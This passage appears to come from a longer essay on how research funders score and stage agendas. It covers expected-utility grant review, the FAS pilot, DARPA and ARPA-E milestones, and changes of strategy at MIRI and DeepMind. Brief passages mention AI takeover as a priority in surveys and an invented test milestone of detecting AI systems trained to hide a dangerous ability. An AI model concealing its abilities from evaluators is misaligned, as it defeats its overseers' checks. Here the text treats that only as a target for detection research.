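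With more raters, a statistical model can estimate everyone's strictness at once. Boudreau's experiment used the same principle. This works only if enough people rate more than one area to connect all the areas, which is hard to arrange if neuroscientists rate only neuroscience. The model also assumes that each rater is equally strict about everything. Boudreau found that reviewers were harsher on work close to their own, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

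Pairwise comparisons don't depend on how strictly each rater scores. Raters see two areas at a time and say which would gain more from an extra $10 million. In a common model, each area has a strength, and the share of people who prefer A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If three-quarters of raters prefer the tests to the theorem, the tests are three times as strong as the theorem. If two-thirds prefer the instrument to the tests, the instrument is twice as strong as the tests and six times as strong as the theorem. The model then predicts that about 86% would prefer the instrument to the theorem, although nobody has compared them directly.

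A list of 105 areas contains 5,460 pairs, but raters need to compare only enough of them to link every area to the rest. The strengths the model estimates show how consistently raters prefer one area to another, not how much better it is. If every rater thinks one area is very slightly better than another, the model treats it as infinitely stronger. Raters should also be able to answer that neither is better, because forcing a choice would hide the hard cases a funder needs to know about.

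A simpler solution is to have one panel judge everything. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) asked more than 20 experts from AI, cybersecurity, national security and policy to pick the ten most important and ten most cost-effective priorities in the whole field. The cost-effectiveness measure took account of importance, the effort required and how much others were already doing. A common panel makes the scores easier to compare, but its members also judge work outside their specialties, so policy specialists help to judge hardware, for example.

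A survey of AI safety leaders in February 2026 also used a single panel, but asked a much vaguer question. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting about threats to humanity's survival and future, asked attendees whether people working on such threats should put more or fewer resources into each one. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the danger of people using AI to seize lasting power averaged +0.78, and the danger of AI systems taking over averaged −0.14. Attendees who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing an AI takeover, while the others leaned towards fewer.

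The organisers also asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and let each respondent choose up to three. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14, behind advocacy and policy. This result is compatible with the enthusiasm of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents, because the two groups were answering different questions. O'Brien and colleagues had left governance off their list, so nobody could prefer it to technical work. An area can also be well worth $10 million even if another area would make better use of the money.

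The leaders' answers are hard to use because each one combines importance, tractability and neglectedness. One attendee thought all the problems were extremely important, so answered mainly by how neglected each seemed. Others may have disagreed about whether the total budget was fixed, so that more for one problem would mean less for another. Critics added that the guests largely shared an outlook and that the organisers had circulated memos calling for more attention to AI-enabled seizures of power. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos. Asking separately about importance and tractability, and stating the budget, would have removed most of the ambiguity, but the choice of guests would still have influenced the results.

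## Scoring proposals by the probability and value of milestones

Funders usually choose between individual proposals rather than whole research areas, and most ask reviewers to give each proposal an overall grade. A middling grade can go to a project that would probably succeed but hardly matter, or to one that would probably fail but matter enormously if it worked. In *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan (2021) propose that reviewers judge the probability of each outcome separately from its value. The funder then multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results to get the project's expected utility.

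### Keeping the chance and the value apart

Under this proposal, a reviewer names the project's main outcome and, if the work could plausibly produce something else as well, a secondary outcome. The reviewer then scores the value of each outcome from 0 to 100 and states its probability, but doesn't give an overall grade. Each outcome's score is its value multiplied by its probability. If a reviewer gives the theorem a value of 90 and a 10% chance, and the AI tests a value of 20 and a 40% chance, the theorem scores 9 and the tests score 8, so the theorem ranks slightly higher even though the reviewer expects it to fail.

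Ordinary review often doesn't calculate a score from the probability and value of success. When Franzoni and Stephan were writing, reviewers for the largest grant programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) graded each proposal on five criteria and then chose an overall score, which no formula tied to the grades. A reviewer who doubted that a project would work could mark it down without considering how much success would be worth. In the mock evaluations described in *Peer review*, a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did.

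This preference for safe work is one of three biases that Alice Wu (2023), in *Risk and Reward in Peer Review*, hopes to reduce. Another is that scores tend to fall after panel discussion. Asking for probabilities doesn't prevent that, but it lets a funder compare the forecasts with the results years later and tell a committee if it has been too pessimistic. The third bias comes from averaging. Suppose the funding line is 8.5 out of 10, four reviewers give a proposal 9 and a fifth gives it 2. The average is 7.6 and the proposal fails. Even if the other four had given it 10, the average would have been only 8.4.

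Franzoni and Stephan split the probability of an outcome into two parts: the chance that what the researchers are looking for exists or happens, and the chance that their method would find it if so. If both are 50%, the outcome has a 25% chance. They exempt theoretical research from the first kind of uncertainty, but the split seems just as useful for the theorem, which may be impossible to prove.

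The method includes secondary outcomes because research often produces something other than what it promised. Franzoni and Stephan's main example is IceCube, a detector at the South Pole that looks for neutrinos (subatomic particles that pass through almost everything) by watching for faint flashes in deep ice. Its planners expected to find clear ice about 500 metres down, but it was about 1,000 metres deeper. Their first instruments sat in ice full of bubbles, where they couldn't do their intended job. The team then realised that the same instruments made an extremely sensitive detector of exploding stars. The drilling also taught glaciologists about deep ice. A reviewer in the 1980s might have predicted the benefit to glaciology but would hardly have predicted the use for detecting exploding stars, so a box for secondary outcomes will capture only some of them.

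### The 2023 pilot

In autumn 2023 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the forecasting platform Metaculus tried a version of the method on five life-science proposals, whose subjects included antibiotic resistance in fish farms and the genes of viruses that infect bacteria. Each proposal was for a focused research organisation, a temporary non-profit that works on one well-defined technical problem. FAS staff and the proposals' authors agreed on two milestones for each, one the authors felt confident of reaching and one more ambitious.

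According to Alice Wu's *Predicting Progress* (2024), the reviewers assumed that each project would get $50 million over five years. For each milestone, they estimated the probability that the project would reach it before 2031 and predicted the scores that experts would give its scientific and social impact in 2032. FAS recruited 20 specialists and received 19 complete reviews, with three to six per proposal.

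The pilot funded none of the proposals. It also had no control group, so it can't show whether ordinary review would have ranked them differently. The proposals and their supplements were only two to four pages long, and reviewers complained that they couldn't judge feasibility without more detail about methods. Wu accepts that this limits the usefulness of the scores. The pilot is better evidence that scientists can answer such questions. Leaving aside complaints about the proposals, two-thirds of the reviewers liked the process or thought it worth pursuing, though some felt they were guessing.

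### A scale on which each point doubles

Franzoni and Stephan didn't specify how much more a value of 80 is worth than a value of 40. The pilot used scores from 1 to 10 on which each extra point doubles the impact, so a score of s stands for an impact of 2^s. A score of 10 stands for 32 times the impact of a score of 5. In *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, Wu and Dworkin argue that this scale fits science better than a linear one, because a few projects have far more impact than the rest. It also leaves reviewers room at the top to distinguish exceptional projects.

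Scores on this scale have to be converted into impacts before they are averaged. If one reviewer gives a milestone 6 and another gives it 10, they have predicted impacts of 64 and 1,024, and the mean impact is 544. Averaging the scores instead gives 8, which stands for an impact of only 256. FAS averaged the impacts and then converted the results back into scores for publication, so a published score of 8.21 stands for a mean impact of 2^8.21, or about 296.

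Averaging impacts protects a bold proposal against one hostile reviewer, but it gives one enthusiastic reviewer a great deal of influence. If four reviewers all score a milestone 5, its mean impact is 32. If one of them changes that 5 to a 10, the mean rises to 280, as if all four had given it about 8. This weakness is serious because Franzoni and colleagues found that specialists at the Novo Nordisk Foundation made their largest errors when they gave the best scores. A funder who uses the doubling scale should at least ask for a written justification of any 9 or 10, and check whether the ranking changes without that score.

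The scale also cannot record harm. FAS labelled a score of 1 "none or negative", but the formula converts it to a small benefit of 2. This hardly matters for a genome map, but it could matter for the AI tests if publishing them would help someone draw out the dangerous ability.

### Two proposals worked through

The correct formula depends on how a proposal's two milestones are related. FAS called them sequential if the second builds on the first and includes it. A project then ends in one of three ways: it reaches nothing, it reaches only the first milestone, or it reaches both. If P1 and P2 are the probabilities of reaching each milestone, and s1 and s2 their impact scores, then

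expected impact = (P1 − P2) × 2^s1 + P2 × 2^s2.

For the pilot's second proposal, reviewers gave the first milestone an 88% chance and a scientific impact score of 6.41, and the second a 36% chance and a score of 8.21. The project therefore has a 52% chance of stopping after the first milestone, with an impact of 85, and a 36% chance of reaching the second, with an impact of 296. The expected scientific impact is 0.52 × 85 + 0.36 × 296, or about 151.

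The fifth proposal had independent milestones, meaning that the project could reach either one without the other. Reviewers gave them chances of 55% and 40% and scores of 7.14 and 6.66. Here the values simply add up, so

expected impact = P1 × 2^s1 + P2 × 2^s2,

which is 0.55 × 141 + 0.40 × 101, or about 118.

The two published formulas for independent outcomes give a different answer because each contains an error. P1 × 2^s1 and P2 × 2^s2 each already include the cases in which the project reaches both milestones. Franzoni and Stephan add the value of joint success a second time, which would give the fifth proposal 171 and put it ahead of the second. The appendix to *Predicting Progress* starts with a correct general equation but then subtracts the value of joint success, which gives 65. The sequential formula in the same appendix is correct.

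The table shows the average forecasts for all five proposals and the expected impacts calculated with the two formulas above. It leaves out social impact.

| Proposal | Chance of milestone 1 | Score | Chance of milestone 2 | Score | Expected scientific impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sequential) | 80% | 7.83 | 41% | 8.22 | 211 |
| 2 (sequential) | 88% | 6.41 | 36% | 8.21 | 151 |
| 3 (sequential) | 68% | 7.07 | 34% | 8.20 | 146 |
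| 4 (unclear) | 72% | 6.58 | 47% | 7.06 | 87 or 132 |
| 5 (independent) | 55% | 7.14 | 40% | 6.66 | 118 |

The number of milestones also affects the score. If FAS had asked only about the second proposal's ambitious milestone, the same project would have had an expected impact of 107 instead of 151. Wu recommends letting the number of milestones vary with the needs of each proposal. That would describe the projects better, but applicants would soon learn that a longer list earns a higher score. The funder, not the applicants, should therefore decide which intermediate results have value of their own.

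### How to write a milestone

The fourth proposal in the table has two possible scores because its milestones were badly worded. It concerns *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that biologists often study, and closely resembles the invented worm instrument. The first milestone was a tool that could stimulate the worm's neurons and record from all of them at once. The second was a computer model that could predict how every neuron would respond when one was stimulated, with an R² above 0.8 (roughly, accounting for more than 80% of the variation in the responses).

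FAS had classed the tool and the model as sequential milestones, since nobody could build the model without the tool. But one reviewer gave the model a lower scientific score than the tool, and two gave it a lower social score. If reaching the second milestone includes reaching the first, it can't be worth less. The reviewer who gave the lower scientific score explained that such a model wouldn't greatly improve our understanding of the brain, so that reviewer was evidently rating the model alone. The others may have been rating the model and the tool together. The proposal scores 132 if the model was rated alone, because the two milestones' values are then added, and 87 if it was rated together with the tool. Wu proposes beginning the second milestone with the words "Complete milestone 1 and" and telling reviewers how the funder has classified the milestones.

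Other milestones had loopholes. The project on bacterial viruses was to screen a library of tens of thousands of genes and "publish promising new interactions for the field to study". One reviewer pointed out that such vague wording rewards researchers for doing something just good enough to count, and suggested splitting the milestone into steps: make the library, confirm that the genes are active under the test conditions, screen them against a panel of 20 viruses, publish, and store the library where others can use it.

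A loophole also distorts the score, because it makes a milestone easier to reach and less valuable when reached. Suppose one reviewer reads a milestone loosely and gives it a 90% chance and a score of 4, while another reads it strictly and gives it a 20% chance and a score of 8. Its expected impact is about 14 on the loose reading and 51 on the strict one. If the funder averages the probabilities and the impacts separately and then multiplies the two averages, as the pilot's method does, the result is 55% × 136, or about 75, which is higher than either reading justifies. It is safer to calculate each reviewer's expected impact first and then average those.

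Some looseness is worth keeping. The fish-farm project had to cut antibiotic resistance in one strain of harmful bacteria by 90%, in a 300-gallon aquarium. The milestone didn't name the strain or the way of delivering the treatment. A reviewer noted that if one strain proved hard to reach, the researchers could switch to another, or try a different delivery method. The milestone set a firm standard for the result and left the method open, which is right when nobody yet knows which technique will work. (If one strain matters much more than the others, of course, the freedom to switch is another loophole.)

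For the three invented agendas, loose milestones and tighter versions might look like this.

| Agenda | Loose milestone | A cheap way to meet it | Tighter milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm instrument | Record from all of a worm's neurons | Record for one second from one dying worm | Record from at least 95% of the neurons in each of 20 healthy worms for ten minutes, with another laboratory checking the count |
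| Theorem | Prove a guarantee about trained neural networks | Prove one for toy networks, or one too weak to rule anything out | Prove an upper limit on error rates that applies to five networks named in advance and is below 10% for each |
| AI tests | Publish tests for a dangerous ability | Publish tests that every AI system fails | Correctly classify 18 of 20 systems from an outside team, which has trained half of them to have the ability and hide it |

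Each milestone would also need a date and a named judge. A good way to find loopholes is to ask someone with no stake in the project to describe the easiest result that would satisfy the milestone's wording. If that result would be worth much less than the researchers' real aim, the milestone needs to be reworded.

Wu and Dworkin consider having the applicants, the reviewers or the funder's programme manager write the milestones. The applicants know the work best, but they gain from milestones that sound grand and are easy to reach, and Wu concludes from the pilot that they shouldn't write them alone. Franzoni and Stephan let each reviewer name the outcomes. This brings in more imagination, but if three reviewers name three different outcomes, the funder can't average their probabilities or easily compare them with what happened. It is probably best for the programme manager to write the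 milestones, the applicants to correct technical mistakes, and the reviewers to challenge the wording before they score anything.

### What still needs agreement

Scoring probability and value separately makes disagreements easier to locate. If two reviewers both give a theorem a 5% chance of being proved, but one scores its impact 4 and the other 9, they disagree only about value, so the funder can ask them about that alone. Reviewers still have to agree on what the scores mean, because a neuroscientist may give a 7 to the same impact that a mathematician would give a 5.

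To give its reviewers a common reference point, FAS asked a separate small group of life scientists to score the average R01, a standard NIH research grant of $1–2 million over three to five years. They gave it 5.2 for scientific impact, plus or minus 1.5, and 3.1 for social impact. The 1.5-point spread is large compared with the differences between the proposals. The second proposal's lead over the fifth, 151 to 118, amounts to about a third of a point on the doubling scale. Because each proposal had its own reviewers, the whole lead could be explained by the fifth proposal's panel being about a third of a point stricter.

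The reference point also reveals a problem with the scale. The reference score of 5.2 is an impact of about 37, so the second proposal's expected scientific impact is about four times that of an average R01, but it would cost between 25 and 50 times as much. If these figures are taken literally, the NIH would get several times more science by spending the $50 million on ordinary grants. Even a project certain to score 10 would have only 28 times the impact of an average R01.

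That conclusion is probably wrong. Focused research organisations are meant for work that ordinary grants support badly, and the impacts of 50 small grants may not add up. It seems more likely that reviewers chose scores by their labels ("exceptional", "transformative") and didn't think through what the doubling implied. A funder comparing projects of different sizes has to divide impact by cost, and the scale has to go high enough for the largest project. Asking reviewers how many average grants a result would be worth might be clearer than asking for a score.

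As with Bromley's scores, the ranking can depend on the weights. The pilot gave scientific and social impact equal weight. With that weighting, the third proposal scores 118 and the second 114, a gap too small to matter, whereas the second ranks higher on scientific impact alone. The pilot's reviewers also found social impact the hardest to score, and wanted to know whether indirect effects counted.

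An expected utility score includes successes that would have happened without the grant, so it doesn't measure tractability either. Wu and Dworkin describe a "but for" score, which is the expected utility with the grant minus the expected utility without it. Suppose the worm instrument would have an impact of 100, with a 50% chance of success if the funder pays and 40% if it doesn't, because others might fund it. The theorem would have an impact of 500, with chances of 5% and 1%. With the grant, the instrument's expected impact is 50 and the theorem's is 25. But the grant adds 10 to the instrument's expected impact and 20 to the theorem's. The pilot assumed that nobody else would do the work, which is plausible for focused research organisations but wrong for many other projects.

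Some probabilities are also little more than guesses. Franzoni and Stephan compare a project whose method has a 20% success rate with one that a reviewer gives a 20% chance while knowing almost nothing about it. The two get the same score, although most people would prefer the first. Franzoni and Stephan would ask reviewers to state how much they know before scoring, and would remove from the ranking any proposal that no one is competent to judge. They suggest funding a first stage when only the probability is unknown, and some exploratory work when only the value is unknown. If both are unknown, they would give universities general funds and let researchers explore.

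A guessed 20% chance of success may even be better than a known 20% if a funder can test the guess cheaply. Suppose the guess averages two equally likely possibilities, that the method almost never works and that it works 40% of the time. The test could show which is true, and the funder could then drop the project or continue with a 40% chance of success.

### Later trials and checks on the forecasts

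Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a larger trial, led from KU Leuven in Belgium. The plan covers 133 proposals and 532 reviews. For each proposal, three reviewers use the standard form. A fourth lists the possible outcomes, scores the value of each from 0 to 10 and its probability from 0 to 100%, and then fills in the standard form. The team multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the results, which avoids the error in the earlier formulas. The trial was due to end in December 2025, and no results appear to have been published.

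The trial has the control group that the pilot lacked, but it assigns forms by the order in which reviewers join. The first three get the standard form and the last gets the new one, so any difference between prompt and late reviewers could look like an effect of the form. The new ranking will also be noisier, because it depends on one reviewer per proposal and the standard ranking depends on three. A difference between the rankings would show only that the form matters. To learn which ranking is better, someone would have to follow the projects for years.

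Franzoni and Stephan have also worked with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, where, according to Wu and Dworkin, Franzoni and Stephan were piloting expected utility. Franzoni and colleagues' study of that foundation's ordinary reviews doesn't test expected utility. The Sloan Foundation (2021) gave $725,614 for Franzoni and Stephan's research on peer review.

Apparently no one has checked the forecasts from the 2023 pilot. They were all conditional on someone funding the projects by 2025, and FAS had no money to give. If a project wasn't funded, there is no outcome to compare with its forecasts. Even if it was, its impact forecasts couldn't be checked until a panel meets in 2032.

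A funder that does pay for projects could check the accuracy of its reviewers' forecasts. The Good Science Project, a newsletter on research funding, argues that agencies should record each reviewer's probabilities and see whether projects given an 80% chance succeed about 80% of the time. They could also compare the accuracy of forecasts made before and after a panel discussion. A search by the newsletter found no funder that had tried this. One reader replied that success is often hard to judge even afterwards. For example, it may be unclear whether a project has succeeded if its new method matches the old one under certain conditions and costs 7% less. A funder can use a well-written milestone to check whether researchers did what they said they would, but not to judge how much it mattered.

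*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) adds that judging a proposal by its result can be unfair, because a sensible idea for a vaccine may fail through unexpected side effects. Probabilities partly meet this objection, since a reviewer who gave the vaccine a 70% chance isn't wrong merely because it failed. But it takes many projects to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. A reviewer whose "80%" projects succeed only 60% of the time still has about a one-in-six chance of seeing at least eight out of ten succeed. Few reviewers will assess even ten projects that are later funded and finished.

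## Deciding at milestones whether to continue

In staged funding, a funder that distrusts a forecast pays for the first part of the work and looks at the result before deciding whether to pay for the rest. A simple example shows how much the early information is worth.

### What a first stage is worth

Suppose an agenda costs $10 million, has a 10% chance of success and would be worth $80 million if it succeeded. A funder who pays for it outright gets back $8 million on average, a loss of $2 million.

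Now suppose that the first $2 million pays for a stage that ends in a test. Call an agenda sound if it would succeed with full funding, and doomed if it wouldn't. The funder can't tell which kind it has, but believes that 90% of sound agendas and 20% of doomed ones would pass the test. Of 100 such agendas, 10 are sound and 90 are doomed, so nine sound ones and 18 doomed ones pass. The funder spends $200 million on first stages and another $216 million on finishing the 27 that passed. The nine successes are worth $720 million, so the funder gains $304 million, or about $3 million per agenda.

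The funder has saved $8 million on each of 72 doomed agendas and wrongly dropped one sound agenda, although the agendas are no better than before.

A worse test can eliminate the gain. If only 40% of sound agendas pass, the funder finishes four sound ones and 18 doomed ones, spends $376 million and gets back $320 million. The average loss is about $0.6 million per agenda, which is better than funding everything outright but worse than funding nothing.

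If s is the share of sound agendas that pass and d the share of doomed ones, then in this example

average gain in millions of dollars = 7.2 × (s − d) − 2.

Only the gap between the two pass rates matters, and the first stage is worth running only if that gap is at least 28 percentage points. A test that everyone passes or everyone fails has no gap, so it can't inform the decision.

The formula is this simple because, without the test, the funder would be indifferent between finishing the agenda and stopping. After spending the first $2 million, it would pay another $8 million to finish and get back $8 million on average. Information is worth most when the funder is indifferent. If the agenda had begun with a 60% chance of success, it would still have a 16% chance after failing the test, worth about $13 million. The funder would pay the remaining $8 million whatever the result, so the test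 would be worth nothing.

To use this method, a funder has to ask its experts how likely the agenda would be to pass the milestone even if it were doomed. That probability is often high, because doomed projects can also reach the easiest early milestones. Astro Teller, who runs X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company, gives the example of a team that wants a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal. The team should start with the monkey, since anyone can build a pedestal. Similarly, the first stage for the invented worm instrument should test whether the neurons survive the dye, before anyone orders the microscopes.

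### Active management at DARPA and ARPA-E

The best-known users of staged funding are DARPA, the US defence department's agency for risky research, and the agencies modelled on it. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the mid-1970s, wrote a list of questions that its staff still put to anyone proposing a programme:

- What are you trying to do, in words without jargon?
- How do people do it today, and what limits them?
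- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will work?
- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What are the mid-term and final exams?

Most of these questions ask about feasibility or importance. The last makes applicants say in advance what evidence would show that they are failing.

DARPA's directors have differed in how strictly they enforced milestones. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues report in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018) that researchers had considerable discretion in the 1990s. Tony Tether, who took over in 2001, made more use of "go/no-go" milestones, which ended a project if the team missed them. Over the same period, academic researchers' share of DARPA's money fell by half, though the total stayed level. Tether was also steering the agency towards military applications,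 so the milestones may not have caused the fall.

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, began funding energy technology in 2009. According to ExecutiveGov, it has since paid for more than 1,000 projects and reviews their milestones and work plans every quarter. ARPA-E (2024) tells grant-holders that it will rate the whole project and each milestone by colour, green for on track and yellow for behind schedule. It also tells them that its view will not always match theirs. Programme directors can end a project, shrink it or extend it.

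Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal records to study how the directors used these powers. The directors changed projects often, most often by changing the timeline. They reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance, so they used their discretion mainly to limit losses and less to put extra money behind projects that were going well. The worked case above has the same bias, because its funder can only stop or continue. A funder that can also expand a successful project should gain more from each test.

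ARPA-E seldom used its power to stop projects. In early 2014, Physics Today's *ARPA–E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* reported that the agency had ended 18 of its 362 projects, or 5%. Some of the 362 had only just started, so the eventual share must be higher, but in the worked case 73% of agendas stop after the first stage. The termination rate doesn't show whether ARPA-E was very good at choosing projects, its milestones were easy to meet, or its staff preferred to give struggling teams more time.

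Extending a deadline can be worth the money. In the harsh version of the worked case, only 40% of sound agendas pass. Suppose every agenda that failed gets a second attempt for another $500,000, and that of those retrying, half the sound ones and 20% of the doomed ones pass. The second attempts change the average result from a loss of $560,000 to a gain of about $60,000.

Goldstein and Kearney also compared projects that ended up the same size. Projects whose budget or timeline had been cut to that size were less likely to produce short-term results than those planned that way. The directors may have been good at spotting weak projects, or losing a quarter of the budget halfway through may be bad for a project. The data fit both explanations because projects were not cut at random.

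Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, with a high tolerance for risk at the start, can make this kind of public research funding more productive. Azoulay and Fuchs, writing with the same two researchers, are more cautious about the model as a whole. One enormous success can justify many failures, and an agency looking for one-in-a-thousand ideas can't show within a few years whether it is finding them. So there is decent evidence that ARPA-E staff manage risk, but very little on whether they find more breakthroughs than a passive funder would.

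### One outside test for rival approaches

Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small things, such as single atoms, to do some calculations that ordinary computers can't do in any reasonable time. Competing companies build them in very different ways. One traps atoms with lasers, another prints circuits on silicon and a third uses particles of light. The number of working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, isn't directly comparable across these designs because some kinds of qubit make far more errors than others.

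DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in 2024, holds every company to a single outside test instead of comparing these internal measures. The test is whether the company's approach can produce, by 2033, a machine whose computing is worth more than it costs. Companies move through three stages, which DARPA describes as follows.

| Stage | What the company has to do | Maximum award | Companies, 8 October 2026 |
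|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describe a useful machine and a plausible way to build it soon | $1 million | 2 |
| B | Plan the research, its risks and the prototypes that would reduce them | $15 million | 7 |
| C | Help a government team check that the machine can be built and would work as intended | $300 million | 6 |

The awards grow as the worked case suggests they should. Paying 20 companies the maximum Stage A award would cost a fifteenth as much as one full Stage C award.

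In October 2026 Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ entered Stage C of DARPA's quantum computing programme, each with a different kind of qubit. They joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had entered through a pilot programme. The programme's managing director told Stanciuc (2026), in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*, that Stage C is where it begins "moving from plans to proof". So the earlier stages tested plans, and even an excellent plan can lead to a machine that doesn't work. DARPA has assessed more than 20 companies and lists 15, but outsiders can't work out how many failed because the list leaves out any that are waiting for their next contract.

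DARPA says the programme is not a competition, and that several companies, one or none may pass. This removes much of the difficulty of choosing between approaches, at least for an agency that can afford to test six at once. DARPA also thinks at least one company will more likely than not succeed by 2033, because the approaches face different obstacles. This could be true even if each company were unlikely to succeed. If six companies each had an 11% chance and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 50%, but it would be only 11% if they all depended on solving the same problem.

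The real companies are somewhere in between. As part of the programme, Microsoft will supply its rival Atom Computing with algorithms and error-correcting codes, according to Stanciuc, so a flaw in those codes could hurt both.

The US Department of Energy does something similar for nuclear fusion, but pays only for results. In May 2023 it chose eight companies for its milestone-based programme. Some use magnets, in various arrangements, to hold hot gas in place, and others crush pellets of fuel with lasers. Each company negotiated its own milestones. According to the Department of Energy's *New Awards from DOE Will Support Acceleration of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2025), Thea Energy had to build and run a single magnet coil of the kind its design depends on, while Focused Energy had to show that it could focus a beam of ions. Outside experts check each result before the government pays,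 and the companies cover more than half the cost.

At the end of the first 18 months, all eight companies had to present an early design for a power plant and a roadmap of the technology it still needed. So the milestones vary with each company's physics, but the companies face the same kind of review on the aims they share.

Two companies had publicly met that requirement by autumn 2026. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* describes a review by 14 independent experts. The department approved Xcimer's laser-driven design in June, and in October World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026) reported an agreement for up to $30.5 million more, again payable as the company meets its milestones. These reviews assessed plans, however, and Stanciuc (2026), in *17 fusion startups have now raised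 over $100M each*, noted in June that no company had yet proved that fusion can generate energy on a commercial scale.

Payment by results protects the taxpayer, since a company that misses a milestone gets nothing for it, but it also limits who can take part. Commonwealth Fusion Systems could build and test a full-size magnet before collecting $8 million for it, but a group of mathematicians has no investors to support it until it finishes a proof. The Department of Energy points out that the eight companies raised over $350 million of private money after it selected them, compared with the $46 million it had committed. Nobody knows how much they would have raised without being selected. Fusion companies around the world raised $2.2 billion in 2025 alone, according to an industry survey cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026).

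Both programmes depend on rivals who want the same thing, but the people behind the worm instrument and the theorem want different things. The theorem and the AI tests have closer aims. The milestone for the AI tests, sorting 20 systems of which half hide a dangerous ability, could also serve for the theorem. The mathematicians would have to turn their guarantee into a verdict on a particular system, which they may not be able to do for years, but both groups could at least agree that the goal is fair.

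### Agendas without natural milestones

A half-finished proof may be worth nothing, and mathematicians who have been stuck for five years sometimes finish in a month. The funder could count the group's papers or partial results instead, but people working on a doomed approach also publish papers, so sound and doomed agendas would pass such a milestone at nearly the same rate.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a better test around 1970. He thought that scientists work in research programmes, each with a core of ideas that its members refuse to give up and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they can adjust. A failed prediction can't refute the core, because members can always change an assumption in the belt instead. Lakatos therefore judged a programme by what these adjustments achieve. A programme is progressive if its adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and at least some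 of these prove true. It is degenerating if its members only adjust it to fit facts that other people have found.

Proposing an unseen planet to explain an unexpected orbit worked for Uranus but not for Mercury. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers defended the theory by proposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune almost exactly where they had calculated it would be. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, which they named Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

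For the theorem, the test would be whether people have learned something new about neural networks from the group's partial results, which experiments then confirmed. For example, a mathematician might use a partial result to predict which of ten networks will fail on unfamiliar data before anyone has tried them. A group that only explains, after the event, why networks behave as engineers already knew they did would be doing badly, even if its papers were very elegant.

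Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test gives scientists no point at which to quit. A degenerating programme can recover, and if scientists may wait indefinitely for that, the test never rules out continuing. If Lakatos sets a deadline, scientists will sometimes abandon a programme just before it would have recovered. Lakatos found the same fault in people who would drop a theory at its first failed prediction.

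Research agendas do sometimes recover after seeming to fail. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the weight of every atom is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute him for a century. Then physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights very close to 35 and 37.

Lakatos replied that he was judging a programme's record, not telling its members what to do. Someone may rationally stay with a degenerating programme if they admit how badly it has done and how risky it is to continue. But a journal may refuse to publish their papers, and a foundation may refuse to fund their work. Feyerabend thought this conceded the point, because the standard itself forbids nothing and the pressure comes from editors and foundations.

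Feyerabend's objection seems right as philosophy of science, but it has less force against a funder, which has to set a deadline because money spent on one agenda can't be spent on another. The funder only needs to know that something else is a better bet this year, not that a degenerating agenda is finished. Prout's idea was rescued by work on radioactivity, a different field, and another century of weighing chlorine would not have saved it. This suggests that a funder can stop paying for an agenda, write down what would change its mind, and look again when the tools change. The tools for mathematics changed a great deal in 2026, so an agenda that a funder dropped as hopeless in 2023 may deserve another look.

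### Two changes of course in AI safety

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had a research agenda with no natural milestones. For years its researchers looked for mathematics that would let people understand and control AI systems more capable than humans. In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research and kept most of the results private. At the end of 2020 it said its leaders thought this effort had largely failed.

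In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, set out a new strategy that put policy first, public communication second and research third. MIRI's leaders had concluded that technical research was extremely unlikely to succeed before someone built dangerously capable systems, and that governments should agree to halt the development of such systems. They still considered the problem as important as before, but thought solving it in the time left was less feasible, partly because they expected those systems sooner.

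The decision deserves some respect, since organisations rarely announce that their founding approach isn't working. But the people who judged the agenda had also designed it, and so much of the work was unpublished that outsiders could hardly check whether they had given up too early or too late. Some of its researchers evidently disagreed about the prospects. Later in 2024, members of MIRI's team on the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents left to continue their work independently. MIRI set up a team to study how an international halt could be enforced, and in September 2025 its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. The book's success is easier to see than progress on a theorem, but the new strategy aims at an agreement between governments, which also has few natural milestones.

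Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had firmer evidence when it changed direction in March 2025. One of its teams studied sparse autoencoders, a tool for understanding what happens inside a neural network. A network represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers that people can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller system that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will match an idea people recognise, such as a particular city or a tone of flattery.

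The field mainly measured progress by how accurately a few features could rebuild the original numbers. The team instead tested whether the features helped to detect harmful requests from users, a practical job that included kinds of request absent from the detector's training data. It compared the features with a much simpler method called a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the original numbers. The probe did almost perfectly, while detectors that used a few of the autoencoder's features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar requests.

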